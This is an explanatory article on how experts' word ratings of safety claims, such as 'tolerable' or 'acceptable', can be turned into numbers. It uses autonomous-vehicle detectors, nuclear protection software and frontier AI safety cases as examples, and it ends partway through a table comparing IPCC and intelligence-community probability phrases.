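# Turning Expert Ratings of Safety Claims into Numbers: Autonomous and Learned Systems

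## Safety claims, expert judgement and ordinal scales

A safety claim states that a system has some safety property, for example that a car will brake for a person in the road or that an aircraft will stay on the runway while it taxis. The claim is either true or false, but often nobody can check it directly, so experts study the evidence and give a rating, usually one word from a short list such as "tolerable" or "acceptable". The people who must act on these ratings tend to want numbers so that they can compare claims, combine several experts' views of the same claim, or work out how doubt about one component affects the whole system. There are several methods for converting the words into numbers, which rest on different assumptions and do not always give the same results.

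### The safety case

Developers of hazardous systems usually present safety claims as part of a safety case, also known as an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British rules for hazardous chemical sites required such a document in the 1980s. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) reports that the practice spread in the autonomous vehicle industry after the standard UL 4600 appeared in 2020. It describes a safety case as consisting of claims, evidence, and the reasoning that connects them. Developers split each claim into smaller and smaller subclaims until a test result or an analysis can support each one directly. The reasoning is usually inductive, meaning that true premises give the conclusion some support without guaranteeing it.

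A safety claim is separate from the confidence someone has in it. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) distinguishes the two in a study of an unmanned aircraft that steers itself along a runway. The claim is that the aircraft stays within two metres of the centreline, and confidence is the probability that it does.

A pedestrian detector makes a convenient small example, since Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete safety case for one. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. When its radar finds an object less than four seconds from collision, a neural network examines the camera image, and if it finds a pedestrian there and further checks agree, the car brakes. Cut down to the bones, the argument runs like this:

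- Top claim: the detector is safe enough for use on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.
- First subclaim: it identifies pedestrians whenever a collision is less than four seconds away.
- Second subclaim: it rejects objects unlike anything in its training data, so that the car does not brake for a "ghost".
- Evidence: test results against numerical targets, for instance that the detector misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and reaches 93% accuracy within 80 metres.

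Even for this narrow use, the full case runs to 34 items, including requirements, data sets, test logs and inspection reports, and much of it depends on opinion. Borg and colleagues took the 93% figure from a worked example in published guidance and then checked that SMIRK could meet it, but meeting a target does not show that the target is strict enough. The team also kept three of the simulator's eight human figures (a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker) out of training for use in the final tests. An expert also has to judge whether three unfamiliar figures are enough.

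Choosing the subclaims also takes judgement. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) breaks down much the same top claim, "The object detection is safe enough", differently. It narrows safety to reliability, leaves security and interpretability undeveloped, divides detection into four functions and ends at a reliability figure for classification. Someone has to judge whether these parts together establish the top claim.

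### What testing can and cannot settle

It is tempting to avoid all this by testing the system until the answer is plain. For modest claims that works. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on p after a clean run, set that chance to 0.05 and solve:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

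For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which leaves p ≈ 3/n. A system with a failure rate above 3/n would have had less than one chance in twenty of producing so clean a record. (Statisticians call the 95% a "confidence level". It describes the testing procedure, and is a different thing from a degree of belief that the claim is true.)

By this arithmetic, 42 independent trials without a miss would support SMIRK's target of a 7% miss rate. The claims that people care about most require far more evidence. To show that a car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, the same formula requires about 300 million miles without a death. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock used the actual American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and calculated that 275 million miles would be needed. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per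 hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

To estimate a death rate of about 1.1 per 100 million miles to within 20%, a developer would have to observe about 96 deaths over some 8.8 billion miles, or roughly 400 years of driving with a hundred cars. Showing that the rate is no higher than this would take fewer miles if the cars caused no deaths. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than that. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence of safety before release, for either deaths or injuries.

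Fleets have since grown much larger. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers in the same areas and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. This is strong evidence about injuries on city streets, but Waymo says it is still too little for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths alone. Almost by definition, the evidence also arrived after the cars were on the road. Waymo uses the crash figures as a check after the fact and relies on its safety case to decide whether a new version of the software is "safe enough" to release.

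### Why learned components make it harder

Mileage statistics describe one system in one set of conditions. In the talk *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini says the main gap in the mathematical models is that they assume neither the vehicle nor its environment changes.

Changes to a vehicle are harder to assess when they affect a component that has learned its behaviour from data. An engineer who edits ordinary software can often say which functions the edit affects, but retraining a neural network may change its response to any image. Asaadi and colleagues point out that further learning can invalidate a safety case that reviewers have already accepted. Strigini thinks it would be crazy to treat an upgraded car as having no experience, but finds it hard to say how much its past driving proves. Waymo's headline comparison pools miles from successive software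 releases, since separating them would weaken the statistics. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports a complaint from MIT researcher Bryan Reimer that the technology may have changed since many of those miles were driven.

A system's surroundings also change. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 and, in a separate incident, one tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but the cars had kept entering closures even after Waymo made corrections following similar incidents in May. The 271 million miles could not have settled whether the cars handle freeway closures safely, because the published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets.

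An engineer can write down the correct output of a brake controller for each input, but nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels make a pedestrian. *The missing link* (2021), on safety cases for perception, explains that developers use machine learning for such tasks because they cannot fully specify them. The lack of a full specification also makes assurance harder, because there is nothing complete to verify the detector against. Borg and colleagues required their detector to recognise people whatever their size or appearance, and tested this with figures from a simulator's catalogue. They excluded people sitting or lying on the road. Strigini adds that failures from imperfect learning occur with high probability in specific situations, so a detector with a low average miss rate may still nearly always miss one kind of pedestrian.

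The case for safety therefore has to rest partly on evidence other than the test record, and Strigini shows how much that evidence can matter. If someone is already 90% confident, from the design, the simulations and the safety monitors, that a car meets a goal stricter than the required one, a quarter of the RAND mileage is enough to reach 95% confidence in the requirement. If they start with only 10% confidence, they need more miles than in the RAND calculation. Confidence here means degree of belief, and people arrive at the starting figure by judgement, weighing up what they know of the design and the development work.

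In practice, experts mostly judge safety claims without using numbers. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases or similar arguments. The most common methods were peer review, comparison with checklists, and the search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or a step of the argument. The interviewees preferred qualitative methods and had misgivings about quantitative ones. The sample was small and came from the interviewers' own professional networks, so it may not represent the field, but it is plausible that experts generally read the argument, look for flaws, and give their opinion of it.

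### Four kinds of scale

Experts often rate a safety claim by choosing a word from an ordered list. To use these ratings in calculations, we need to know which arithmetic is valid for them. The usual starting point is Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). Stevens, a Harvard psychologist, was responding to a British committee that had debated for seven years whether anyone could measure human sensation, and had failed to agree. He proposed to call any assignment of numerals by a consistent rule "measurement", and he distinguished four kinds.

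| Scale | What the numbers record | Relabelling that loses nothing | Calculations it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any swap that keeps different things different | Counts, most common category | Numbers on football players |
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that preserves order | Median, percentiles | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and equal differences | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Mean, standard deviation | Temperature in Celsius |
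| Ratio | Order, equal differences and equal ratios, with a true zero | Multiply by a positive constant | Coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) | Length, weight |

Each scale also permits the calculations listed above it. The third column is the most important. Inches and centimetres are equally good ways of recording length, so a finding about length should be the same in both. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) states Stevens's rule in these terms, allowing only statistics that stay the same when one legitimate set of numbers replaces another.

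An ordinal scale fixes only the order of its labels, so any numbers in the right order will do. For example, three stones ranked by which scratches which can be labelled 1, 2 and 3 from softest to hardest. Two specimens of the middle stone then have an average of 2, and so do one soft specimen and one hard one. If the hardest stone is relabelled 30, the labels still match every scratch test, but the mixed pair now has an average of 15.5. The difference between the averages therefore reflects the choice of labels rather than the hardness of the stones. Medians are safer because the middle item stays in the middle under any relabelling that keeps the order.

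"Acceptable" is a better rating than "tolerable", but the order alone does not determine how much better. If one claim ranks above another under one set of scores but below it under another set that keeps the ratings in the same order, the ratings support neither ranking.

Stevens himself admitted that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal and that, strictly, they should not compute means from them, but he said that doing so "leads to fruitful results" in many cases. He wrote that the size of the error depends on how unequal the intervals are. Others have rejected his whole classification of scales as a guide to analysis. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who build Stevens's categories into statistical software have never dealt with the criticisms made when he proposed them, and ignore decades of progress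 in data analysis.

That is a fair objection to using the four types as a list of forbidden calculations, but a weaker one to the narrower point about relabelling. An analyst can average ordinal ratings, but the average depends on an assumption about the distances between the words, and that assumption needs its own defence. The defence matters more than usual for safety claims, since a decision to release a vehicle may depend on which claim ranks higher.

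### Five assessors, two claims

In an invented example, five assessors review a learned pedestrian detector and rate two claims about it. Claim A is that the detector finds pedestrians early enough for the car to brake. Claim B is that it does not mistake other objects for pedestrians. For each claim, every assessor picks one of four words taken from research on safety arguments. From worst to best, they are rejectable, opposable, tolerable and acceptable. The chosen word has to express the assessor's opinion of both the claim and the evidence for it.

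| | Rejectable | Opposable | Tolerable | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Claim B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The four words form an ordinal scale. The median rating is "tolerable" for claim A and "acceptable" for claim B, which favours B. The worst rating is "tolerable" for A and "rejectable" for B, which favours A. Both comparisons hold under any relabelling that keeps the words in order, but they lead to opposite conclusions about which claim is better supported. No assessor objects to A or is enthusiastic about it, while B has satisfied three assessors but not two others. An average could favour either claim, depending on the scores chosen for the words.

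## What an expert states when rating a safety claim

Suppose an assessor rates claim A, that the detector finds pedestrians early enough for the car to brake, as "acceptable". The assessor may mean that the claim is probably true, that there is plenty of evidence for it, or that the remaining doubt is small enough to tolerate. The rating can combine all three meanings, and two assessors may weight them differently.

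### Belief, evidence and values

Belief, the simplest part to define, is the assessor's confidence that the claim is true, expressed as a probability. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), whose Assurance 2.0 method is used to build and check safety cases, stress in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that this probability is a subjective judgement. It depends on the assessor as well as the claim, so two competent people who have read the same files may give different numbers.

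Equal beliefs can also rest on very different evidence. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence on the odds that a claim is true:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false).

One assessor starts at even odds and then sees test results that are 19 times as likely if claim A is true as if it is false. The odds become 19 to 1, a probability of 0.95. Another assessor trusts the developer, starts at 9 to 1, and reaches the same 0.95 after seeing results that are only 2.1 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the developer's reputation later proves undeserved, the second assessor's belief will fall much further than the first's.

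Bloomfield and Rushby keep these two quantities apart. They use the logarithm of the ratio to check whether the evidence can tell a true claim from a false one, and the probability after the evidence as the measure of confidence. An assessor with only four words to choose from cannot report both. (Belief functions, which a later section explains, give the gap in the evidence its own number, the uncommitted belief.)

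The third ingredient is a value judgement. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023), which sets out Waymo's approach, starts from the car industry's definition of safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. The standard ISO 26262 calls a risk unreasonable if people judge it "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". An expert who knows from test data how often a detector misses pedestrians must still judge whether that rate is acceptable by society's moral standards.

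### The acceptance threshold

Decision theory can separate the value judgement from the belief. Let p be the assessor's probability that the claim is true, F the loss from accepting a false claim, and R the loss from rejecting a true one. Count correct decisions as costing nothing. Then:

- accepting has an expected loss of (1 − p)F, and
- rejecting has an expected loss of pR.

Accepting is at least as good when (1 − p)F ≤ pR. Adding pF to both sides gives F ≤ p(F + R), so the rule is to accept when

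p ≥ F/(F + R).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the losses. If a false acceptance is 9 times as bad as a false rejection, the threshold is 0.90. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99.

The ratio can differ between claims. If claim A is false, the car may hit someone. If claim B is false, the detector mistakes other objects for pedestrians, and the car may brake unnecessarily. That is dangerous when another car is close behind, but usually less dangerous than hitting someone. An assessor might set the ratio at 99 for A and 9 for B. With a belief of 0.95 in each claim, this assessor accepts B and rejects A. Rejecting a claim can also reduce safety, because a braking system that stays in the laboratory can't prevent collisions on the road.

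The ratio can also differ between assessors. Here are four invented assessments of claim A, cut down to a choice between accepting and rejecting:

| Assessor | Belief that A is true | F/R | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 9 | 0.90 | Accept |
| 2 | 0.95 | 99 | 0.99 | Reject |
| 3 | 0.92 | 9 | 0.90 | Accept |
| 4 | 0.995 | 99 | 0.99 | Accept |

Assessors 1 and 2 hold the same belief but give different ratings. Assessors 3 and 4 give the same rating, although assessor 3 has 16 times as much doubt as assessor 4. Assessors 2 and 3 are the most awkward pair, because the more confident of the two gives the worse rating. "Acceptable" still ranks above "tolerable", but when the ratings come from different people, the better rating may not reflect the stronger belief. Choosing better scores for the words cannot fix this. A four-word scale also has three boundaries, and assessors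 may place each one differently.

The rule omits a third option, asking for more evidence, which is often sensible when p is close to the threshold and another test is cheap. It also doesn't specify whose losses count. The developer bears most of the losses from a delay and pedestrians bear most of those from a false acceptance, so it is odd to let each assessor settle the ratio privately. Bloomfield and Rushby note that assessors often strike the balance between cost and confidence informally and do not always state it. It would be better for assessors to report p and for the body accountable for the decision to set and publish the threshold.

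### Probabilities inside the claim

Many safety claims contain a probability of their own, which is easy to confuse with the assessor's confidence in the claim. The licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, involved both in the early 1990s. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recount in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* that the software in the main protection system was originally allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a stronger claim could be made for a simpler hardware backup. The regulators accepted the new figure, and later testing supported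 it.

The discussion did not make clear how confident the assessors were in either figure, or how confident the regulator needed to be. A group set up afterwards to study safety software considered a principle that assessors should be "as confident as reasonably practicable", alongside the British rule that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. By 2011, nobody had adopted the proposed principle.

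An expert who is 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands has given both a limit on the system's failure rate and a measure of what the expert knows about the system. More testing can raise the confidence without changing the limit. For example, an assessor who starts by treating every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely needs 4,602 demands without a failure to reach 99% confidence in a claim of at most one failure in 1,000. The calculation assumes that the tests represent real use and that the testers notice every failure. Doubt about either assumption lowers the confidence, usually by an amount that someone has to judge.

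*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) distinguishes internal from external assessments of probability. In an internal assessment, the probability is part of the claim, and the argument has to justify it. In an external assessment, the claim is a statement such as "the system has no critical faults", and assessors assign a probability that it is true. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against confusing 99.9% confidence that the system has no critical faults with a claim that it is more than 99.9% reliable.

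Getting from one to the other takes a further step. A system with no critical faults never has a critical failure, so

P(failure on a demand) = P(system is faulty) × P(failure on a demand | system is faulty).

If an expert is 90% confident that a system has no faults, and there is evidence that a faulty version would fail at most once in 100 demands, then the chance of failure on a given demand is at most 1 in 1,000. The 1-in-100 limit needs separate evidence because the expert's 90% confidence is only about whether faults exist.

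### How doubt limits a failure claim

At one stage of the Sizewell discussions, people seemed to reason roughly that if they were fairly confident of one failure in 10,000, they could claim only one in 1,000 and treat that figure as true. Bishop and colleagues asked when this reasoning is justified.

Let P be the unknown probability of failure on a demand. The expert is willing to say only that P is no greater than y, with confidence 1 − x. The probability that the next randomly chosen demand fails is the average of P over the expert's beliefs. To find the worst case, push those beliefs as far towards failure as the expert's statement allows. The share 1 − x, which lies somewhere between 0 and y, moves up to y. The remaining share x moves up to 1, where the system fails every time. This gives

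P(failure on a random demand) ≤ (1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

With doubt x = 0.01 and a claimed bound y = 0.0001 (one failure in 10,000), the result is 0.010099, or about one failure in 100. Making the claim a hundred times stronger, at one in a million, only lowers the result to 0.010001, while halving the doubt instead nearly halves it. To justify a figure of one in 1,000 with a claim of one in 10,000, the expert would need 99.91% confidence in that claim.

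This bound is demanding for systems with strict targets. Aviation rules allow no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, so an assessor's doubt would have to be below one in a billion. Bloomfield and Rushby call a requirement of that kind "completely implausible" in their 2022 report.

The derivation assumes that the expert's confidence is a sound probability and that nothing is known about how the doubt is spread. It also applies only to a single demand. The doubt concerns one fixed system, so the results of successive demands can't be treated as independent. In the worst case, there is a 1% chance that the system always fails and a 99% chance that it fails once in 10,000 demands. The chance of surviving 1,000 demands is then 0.99 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.90. Raising 1 − 0.010099 to the power of 1,000 would wrongly give about 0.00004. Bishop and colleagues warn that the most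 pessimistic beliefs for one measure are generally not the most pessimistic for another, so an analyst has to work out the worst case separately for each.

A system that fails every time would give itself away on the first demand, so even a little successful operation rules out the worst case and tightens the bound. Bishop and colleagues calculated by how much for a claim of 5 failures in 10,000 demands. The table gives the worst-case failure probability, expressed as failures per 10,000 demands:

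| Demands so far without failure | 10% doubt | 1% doubt | 1% doubt and 50% belief in no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,005 | 105 | 102 |
| 1 | 268 | 30 | 28 |
| 10 | 42 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 13 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 1.9 |

In the first two columns of results, the figure approaches 5 but never falls below it, however long the system runs without failure, because the method places all of the expert's favourable belief exactly at the claimed bound. In the last column, the expert also gives a 50% chance that the system has no faults at all, and the worst case drops below the original claim within 50 demands. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find the chance of no faults easier to judge than the chance of some tiny but non-zero failure rate, since people are poor at judging the extremes of a distribution.

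Later research builds on this idea under the name of conservative Bayesian inference. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2022 report describes a result by Strigini and Povyakalo about surviving a long series of demands. If c is the confidence that a system has no faults and q the chance that a faulty one fails on each demand, the probability of surviving n demands is

c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ.

The first term does not shrink as n grows. If c is above 0.9 and the system already has a failure-free record more than a tenth as long as the n demands ahead, the worst-case chance of surviving all n is well above c. Test flights amount to far less than a tenth of an aircraft type's lifetime flying, but they may be enough to cover the first six months with a small fleet. Those months then provide the record for the next, larger period. A further refinement replaces "no faults" with "no faults, or a minuscule chance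 of failure".

These results suit conventional software better than a learned detector. An engineer may have some reason to believe that a short, formally checked program is exactly right. SMIRK's target allowed a 7% miss rate, so its assessors could hardly claim that the detector never fails. They would have to make that argument about the whole vehicle, including its other safeguards, and make it again after retraining.

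### A strong claim or a weaker one

Since doubt matters so much, a developer may do better to claim less. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) discusses this choice for the risk that people use an AI model in cyberattacks. A developer could claim that the model poses no cyber risk and accept lower confidence in the argument, or claim with more confidence that the probability of harm above a stated number of dollars or deaths is no more than some percentage. The paper treats the resulting belief in safety as a function of the probability of safety stated in the claim and the confidence in the argument for it, but does not specify the form of the function.

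The bound of Bishop and colleagues is one way to fill it in. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that there is no chance of serious harm, and 99% confident that the chance is at most 1%. The strong claim has doubt x = 0.05 and permitted risk y = 0, which gives a worst case of 5%. The weaker claim has x = 0.01 and y = 0.01, which gives 1.99%. The weaker claim is better by this measure. In general, weakening a claim lowers the worst case if it removes more doubt than it adds in permitted risk.

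The comparison assumes that a false claim always leads to serious harm. If serious harm would follow a false claim at most 20% of the time, the worst-case probability of harm for the strong claim falls to 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%. For the weaker claim it is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.2, or 1.19%, so the order reverses. The choice therefore depends on how likely serious harm could be if the claim is false, which can't be determined from the claim or the confidence in it.

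Another advantage of the weaker claim is that the assessor doesn't have to decide what risk is acceptable. The top claim in the safety case that Barrett and colleagues examined is that deployment "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", so anyone who rates it has to decide what is unacceptable. When a claim states limits on money, lives and probability, other people can see and dispute that decision, and the assessor is left with a question of fact. Established industries have standards that link a required level of safety to a required amount of assurance work. Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for frontier AI, so each developer had to decide for itself how much assurance work was enough.

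### Scoring the parts separately

Another response to the mixing is to replace the single rating with several. Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues (2026) propose this for automated driving in *Assessing a Safety Case*, a paper for the engineering society SAE International. They score each claim for procedural support, meaning a specified process is behind it, and for implementation support, meaning there is proof that people applied the process. They separately assess the status of each piece of evidence, regardless of the claim it supports.

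For claim A, procedural support might depend on a written method for choosing the test scenarios, and implementation support might depend on records showing that the team used that method for the current version of the detector. An assessor who would have said "tolerable" can instead report that the method is good but the records are poor, so the developer knows what to fix. Schnelle and colleagues intend the results mainly for internal improvements like this.

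The scheme separates different kinds of support, but the assessor must still decide how strongly to believe the claim given that support. Two people could agree on every score for claim A and still disagree about how likely the detector is to find pedestrians in time. Someone also has to decide what score is high enough, so the scheme still needs an acceptance threshold. Schnelle and colleagues describe the assessment as "not conclusive on its own" and as a starting point for judging the credibility of a whole safety case.

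Waymo's 2023 approach comes closer to isolating the value judgement. For each acceptance criterion, its safety case has one subclaim that the criterion is reasonable and another that credible evidence shows the system meets it. For SMIRK, the first subclaim would be that a 7% limit on the miss rate is strict enough, and the second that the detector stays within that limit. An expert could be almost certain of the second but have serious doubts about the first, and separate ratings would show this difference.

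Whoever decides whether to release the software must still combine the separate judgements. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria that Waymo uses for this, without publishing numerical targets. They say the different risks cannot currently be added up into one figure, so the reviewers weigh numbers and qualitative findings together. Assessors also use words with hidden thresholds at this stage. For instance, when a safety requirement has not passed its checks, Waymo tracks the resulting risk if assessors rate it above "Very Low".

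Outside reviewers have begun to check how companies make such assessments. In October 2025 AVSC (2025), an industry consortium, published a best practice for assessing whether evidence supports the claims in a safety case. The following month Waymo (2025) announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme and found that it followed all of that guidance. The auditors read Waymo's policies and interviewed staff to see whether they applied those policies. Their finding is evidence that Waymo assesses its claims carefully and may reasonably raise an outsider's confidence in those claims, but the auditors did not assign a probability to any of them.

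## Assigning numbers to the words on a scale

To average the five assessors' ratings of the pedestrian detector, someone has to choose a number for each of the four words. The assessors supplied only an order, so the numbers must come from elsewhere, such as a convention, software, an official codebook or a study of how people use the words.

### Equal spacing and the reversal

The usual convention assigns 0 to the worst word and 1 to the best, and spaces the others evenly between them. On the four-word scale, "opposable" becomes 1/3 and "tolerable" 2/3. All five assessors called claim A "tolerable", so its average is 0.667. Claim B received two ratings of "rejectable" and three of "acceptable", so its average is (2 × 0 + 3 × 1)/5 = 0.600, which is lower than claim A's.

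Someone else may think "tolerable" expresses only weak approval of a safety claim and place it halfway up the scale, with "opposable" at 0.2. Claim A then averages 0.5 and claim B still averages 0.6, so B ranks higher. Both sets of scores keep the words in the same order, and no assessor has changed a rating.

| Rejectable | Opposable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Average for A | Average for B | Ahead |
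|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.600 | A |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.600 | B |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | Tie |

Let r, t and a be the scores for "rejectable", "tolerable" and "acceptable". The score for "opposable" drops out because nobody chose it. Claim A averages t and claim B averages 0.4r + 0.6a, so A is ahead when

t > 0.4r + 0.6a, or equivalently a − t < ⅔(t − r).

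A wins if the step from "tolerable" to "acceptable" is less than two-thirds the size of the step from "rejectable" to "tolerable", but we can't tell from the ratings whether it is.

Some comparisons come out the same under any scores that respect the order of the words. If, for every word on the scale, at least as many assessors gave the first claim that word or better as gave it to the second, the first claim's average will be at least as high. Neither A nor B passes this test against the other. All five assessors gave A "tolerable" or better, against three for B, but three gave B "acceptable", against none for A. This check is worth running before choosing any scores, because if one claim passes, there is no need to argue about spacing.

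Equal spacing is attractive mainly because it seems neutral when nobody knows how big the gaps are, but the numbers it gives depend on how many words the designer of the rating form chose. Suppose the designer adds "good" between "tolerable" and "acceptable", and none of the five assessors picks it. Equal spacing now puts "tolerable" at 0.5 instead of 0.667, which moves B ahead of A.

### Yamamoto's five integers

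Yamamoto, a software researcher, proposed scores specifically for the claims in a safety argument. Graydon and Holloway examined this method and eleven others for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). An analyst rates each piece of evidence as strongly unsatisfied (−2), unsatisfied (−1), unknown (0), satisfied (1) or strongly satisfied (2). A claim that rests on one piece of evidence takes that evidence's score. A claim with several subclaims takes the weighted average of their scores. The analyst chooses the weights, which must add up to one.

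Yamamoto's own example is a system for managing devices on a local network. The claim that the system is secure has three subclaims. Two of them, that the system monitors abnormal events and that it controls access to devices, score 2 and have weights of 2/5 each. The third, that it can encrypt its communications, scores −2 because the system sends plain text, and has a weight of 1/5. The security claim therefore scores

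(2/5 × 2) + (2/5 × 2) + (1/5 × −2) = 1.2,

which is better than "satisfied", for a system with no encryption.

Graydon and Holloway constructed a safety example that shows the same weakness. A system has ten hazards. The evidence that engineers have dealt with nine of them scores 2. The only evidence about the tenth is the responsible engineer's opinion that it is probably not under control, which scores −1. The average over the hazards is 1.7. Averaging this with a score of 2 for the claim that the engineers have found all the significant hazards gives the top claim 1.85, close to "strongly satisfied". If the engineers instead describe the first nine hazards as a single broad one, the average over the hazards falls to 0.5 and the top claim gets 1.25, even though the system and the evidence are the same.

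Equal weights are part of the problem, and an analyst could give the neglected hazard a larger weight. But Yamamoto's paper does not explain how to choose weights, and its example gives the main components equal ones. Even if bad evidence gets a negative number, good evidence elsewhere can still cancel it out.

A score of 0 is also ambiguous. An analyst who knows nothing about a subclaim scores it 0, but a claim with one strongly satisfied and one strongly unsatisfied subclaim of equal weight also scores 0. Readers therefore can't tell from the score alone whether a claim needs investigation or already has a known fault.

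Assigning integers also assumes how far apart the words are. The pedestrian scale has no word for "unknown", so an analyst might match its four words to −2, −1, 1 and 2. Claim A would then average 1 and claim B 0.4. Skipping zero makes the step from "opposable" to "tolerable" twice as large as each of the other two. It also puts "tolerable" three-quarters of the way up the scale, which favours A even more than equal spacing does.

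### Ranked nodes

A word such as "high" seems to cover a range of values, so a single point may misrepresent it. *Using Ranked Nodes to Model Qualitative Judgments in Bayesian Networks* (Fenton, Neil and Galan Caballero, 2007) instead gives each word a range within the interval from 0 to 1. With five words, "very low" covers 0 to 0.2, "low" covers 0.2 to 0.4, and so on up to "very high". The software calculates with these numbers but shows the user only the words.

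The method was designed for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables connected by probabilities. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the variables that influence it. If a variable depends on two others, and all three are rated on five-word scales, the table has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 entries, which experts find very hard to fill in consistently.

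In a project for a telecoms company, engineers filled in such a table by hand to show how the effectiveness of testing depends on the quality of the testing staff and process. They expected better staff and a better process to produce better testing, but in their table, when the staff were "medium", improving the process from "low" to "high" reduced the most probable effectiveness from "high" to "medium".

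With ranked nodes, the engineers only had to agree on a few parameters. They began with the extremes. Very poor staff with a very good process should give "low" effectiveness, and very good staff with a very poor process should give "high". A weighted average that counts staff three times as heavily as process fits both statements. Taking the middle of each slice, the two cases give

- (3 × 0.1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.3, the middle of "low", and
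- (3 × 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.7, the middle of "high".

The software then spreads probability around this average with a bell curve cut off at 0 and 1. The engineers chose a variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1, or half the width of a slice). In the first case, about 68% of the probability falls in "low" and about 16% in each of the neighbouring words. When a strength cannot make up for a weakness, the method allows a weighted minimum instead of the average.

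The new method saves a lot of labour. Six experts had spent 72 person-hours on the most complex table in one safety assessment model, and Fenton and colleagues estimated that the new method would take 6. For the whole model, they estimated 28 hours instead of 171. They acknowledge that the case study is not a full validation, and that the experts' hand-made table is "in no sense 'correct'" as a standard for comparison. There is good evidence that ranked nodes help experts express a consistent opinion quickly, but much weaker evidence that the slices are in the right places.

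The slices are equal in width, so their midpoints are equally spaced and the method still assumes equal distances between the words. On the pedestrian scale, each word gets a slice of width 0.25, and the midpoints give claim A an average of 0.625 and claim B 0.575. If each assessor's opinion could lie anywhere within the chosen slice, A's average could range from 0.50 to 0.75 and B's from 0.45 to 0.70. These ranges overlap so much that the claims cannot be ranked from the slices alone.

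The software also lets users switch from five words to seven with one click, without changing the weights. If the two extra words go at the ends of the scale, the middle of "high" moves from 0.70 to about 0.64. The numbers measure position on a scale of quality, so "very high" at 0.8 or above does not mean an 80% chance that a claim is true. An analyst who wants probabilities needs a different mapping.

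### Official codebooks

Some organisations publish a list that fixes a probability range for each phrase. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, gives its authors one. The American intelligence agencies have another in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets their standards for written analysis.

| Phrase | IPCC | ICD 203 |
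|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (IPCC), almost certain (ICD 203) | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not (IPCC), roughly even chance (ICD 203) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely (IPCC), almost no chance (ICD 203) | 0–1% | 1–5% |

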